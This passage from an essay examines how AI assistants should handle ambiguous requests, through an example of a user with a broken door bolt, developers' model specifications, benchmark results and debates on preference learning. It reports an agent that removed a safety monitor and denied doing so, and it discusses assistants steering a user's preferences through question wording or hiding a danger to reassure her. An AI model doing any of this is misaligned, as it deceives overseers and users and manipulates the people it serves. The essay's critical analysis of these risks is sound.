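Real answers can be wrong, which makes asking less useful. Suppose the assistant can't show Ana the bolt, and her answer points to the correct reading 80 percent of the time, perhaps because she is half asleep. If she says she only wants the feeling, the probability of the experience reading rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. Reassurance is better than the silent repair only if that probability is above two thirds, so the assistant would repair the bolt whatever she said, and the question is worth nothing. If her answers were right 90 percent of the time, the question would be worth 1.3.

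Asking can also make one of the options less valuable. If the assistant asks, "Do you want the door fixed, or do you only want to feel better about it?", Ana learns that the door needs fixing. If reassurance is then worth only 2 to her on the experience reading, even a perfect answer raises the expected value only from 7 to 7.6. The assistant would do better to ask before anything breaks. It could ask whether Ana would want it to wake her if the bolt failed at night and nobody could repair it until morning. It could also ask whether she would prefer a secure door she never found out about or a feeling of security without a secure door.

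All of this assumes the correct reading is on the assistant's list. Ana might feel unsafe because a former partner keeps phoning her, which has little to do with the bolt or the alarm. Asking "What's worrying you?" might reveal this, but asking about the door would not.

### What developers tell their models

Developers already give language models written guidance on interpreting requests. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 revision, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. The revised Spec has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

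*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage close to Ana's case. The passage criticises models that follow instructions only literally or optimize for immediate approval, but it also warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it can raise these points with them. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

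An assistant that followed this passage would tell Ana about the bolt and let her choose. It wouldn't mute the alarm just because she would approve that evening, or treat its estimate of 0.7 for the state reading as her consent to an expensive new door. In the expected-value calculation, Ana's answer is valuable only if it leads to a better action, whereas OpenAI also cares about who makes the decision.

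Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives. This is very close to the conclusion of the calculation. The model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

Other parts of the update limit what a model may infer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz adds that the model should adjust to this context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. Ana's request for soothing music last week is weak evidence that she wants soothing news about her door. Users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model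 shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for requests about experiences. An example in which an assistant hides a broken lock from a frightened user would be easy to judge. A more useful example would have a user who has asked not to hear bad news at night, a bolt that fails at two in the morning, and a locksmith who can't come until eight.

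Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, puts more weight on explaining its reasons. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and plays a crucial role in training, and Anthropic wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains that the document sets out its intentions and the reasons behind them at length. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A rule about ambiguous requests is easier to test, since an examiner can check whether the model asked for clarification. A model that understood the reasons for asking might do better with a request that no rule anticipated, but developers would find it harder to test that understanding.

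### Whether models notice and ask

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the update, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In Ana's house, that would be like muting the alarm and telling her it was still on.

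OpenAI has measured how consistently its models follow the Spec, in tests that also cover personality and tone. The models tested predate the October revision.

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance rose substantially from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then levelled off. "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, generally complied more than "Instant" models released around the same time. This is encouraging because noticing that a request has two readings probably takes some thought. But an overall rate doesn't measure how a model handles ambiguity. A model could comply 87 percent of the time and still guess at nearly every ambiguous request, if few requests in the test were ambiguous.

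One benchmark scores AI assistants on six behaviors that support human agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Support was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between developers and between behaviors. Neither greater capability nor training models to follow instructions consistently increased support, so developers can't count on a more capable model to ask better questions. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding value manipulation. A model can therefore score well overall and still steer what people want, which is worrying because clarifying questions can do that too.

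Yuan and colleagues' small study of ambiguous social situations also suggests that models settle on an interpretation too quickly. Training on immediate ratings may contribute to this. An evaluator who rates a single reply sees an attempt to help if the model guesses but only a question if it asks, because the benefit of asking comes a turn later, after the rating.

None of this work tests whether models distinguish wanting an experience from wanting a state of the world. A suitable test would include requests for which the two readings call for different actions, where the model should ask, and requests for which one action satisfies both, where it should act without asking. Without the second group, a model that asked about every request would get a perfect score, even though its unnecessary questions would exhaust users.

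### Wants that take shape in the asking

The calculation assumes that Ana already wants either the feeling or the door, and that a good question will reveal which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption. They call the usual approach to alignment *preferentist* because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and tries to satisfy them. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when they have to choose. Ana may therefore not have a preference for the assistant's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to describe until it asks her.

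In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from psychological evidence that asking about a preference is itself an intervention in how the preference forms. People favour a medical treatment more when a description gives the chance of survival than when it gives the equivalent chance of death. Their preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After making a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

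The assistant could ask Ana "Shall I stop those warnings for you?" or "Shall I stop telling you that your door doesn't lock?" Both questions offer to mute the alarm, but they would probably get different answers. An assistant that scored higher when Ana was easier to satisfy would have a reason to choose the first wording. In the calculation, persuading her that she only wants the feeling raises the value of reassurance from −4 to 10, even though no locksmith has fixed the door.

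She may also want both things in different ways. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to an outcome, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Ana's wish for relief from the warnings at midnight may be a short-term want, while security is one of her lasting values. Asking which one she "really" wants would then force her to make an unnecessary choice.

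Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single scale can always represent what people value. Ana may have no settled rate at which she would trade a calm night for a secure door, in which case the table's 10 and −10 would be more precise than her values are. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. They propose aligning a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on the standards for that role.

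This proposal handles the broken bolt easily. People expect whoever looks after a house to report a door that won't lock, just as they expect a mechanic to mention worn brakes. An assistant that followed this norm would tell Ana about the bolt whatever probability it gave to the experience reading, and it would gain nothing by changing her mind.

### The preference learner's reply

A defender of preference learning can accept that people construct many preferences on the spot but deny that they construct all of them. The evidence that Kanwal and Tran review gives this reply some support, since choices change preferences most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Asking people about the lighting might well create a preference about it, but asking about the front door is less likely to create the wish for one that locks.

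A system can also infer some wants from others without asking, because people value many things for what those things lead to. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who has never thought about whether he wants a scorpion in his bedroom. We can still be confident that he doesn't, because a scorpion would threaten his health, which he almost certainly values.

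An ordinary utility function discards this structure. It can represent that Miriam, in de Font-Reaulx's example, values both a flu vaccination and not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccination *because* it prevents flu. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + sum over i of Impact(o, x_i).

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o in itself. Impact(o, x_i) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome, x_i, according to the person's own model of the world.

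For Ana, let o be a quiet phone and x a secure door, and suppose that a secure door is worth 10 and an insecure one 0. The door is secure on 80 percent of quiet evenings and never when the phone shows an alert. De Font-Reaulx specifies that the impact calculation should imagine *making* the outcome happen, without drawing any conclusions about its usual causes. Making the phone quiet doesn't move the bolt, so the door is just as likely to be secure with a quiet phone as with a noisy one, and the impact is 0. A learner that compared quiet evenings with the others would instead calculate an impact of 0.8 × 10 − 0 × 10 = 8.

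The only remaining term is r(o), any value the quiet itself has for Ana. A learner that represents why she values a quiet phone can work out that muting the alarm does not make the door more secure. It still has to learn r(o), and "Why do you want to feel safe?" may be a better question than asking her to choose a reading. If she answers "So that I can stop checking the door", the feeling matters to her largely because of the door, whereas "So that I can sleep" means the feeling is useful to her apart from the door.

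This is a good reply to the charge that preference learning ignores people's reasons, though it requires richer models than the reward functions developers usually fit. It answers the demand for norms less well. De Font-Reaulx himself asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe that smoking has negligible effects on their health, and knowing exactly what the smoker wants, and why, doesn't answer that question.

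Norms can't replace estimates of what people want. A good assistant has to know whether this user likes hearing about every repair, and it can't learn that from an ideal that applies to all assistants. The more convincing approach is to use norms to limit the options and estimates to choose among the rest. In Ana's case, a norm against hiding dangers rules out reassurance while the bolt is broken. The assistant can then choose only between the silent repair and the repair with proof, so a perfect answer from her would be worth at most 0.7, because it could only spare her the demonstration.

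Sometimes the norm depends on what the person wants. Doctors are expected to be honest, but a good doctor usually respects a patient's request not to hear a prognosis. If Ana has asked her assistant not to give her bad news at night, the assistant has to judge whether she had a broken lock in mind.
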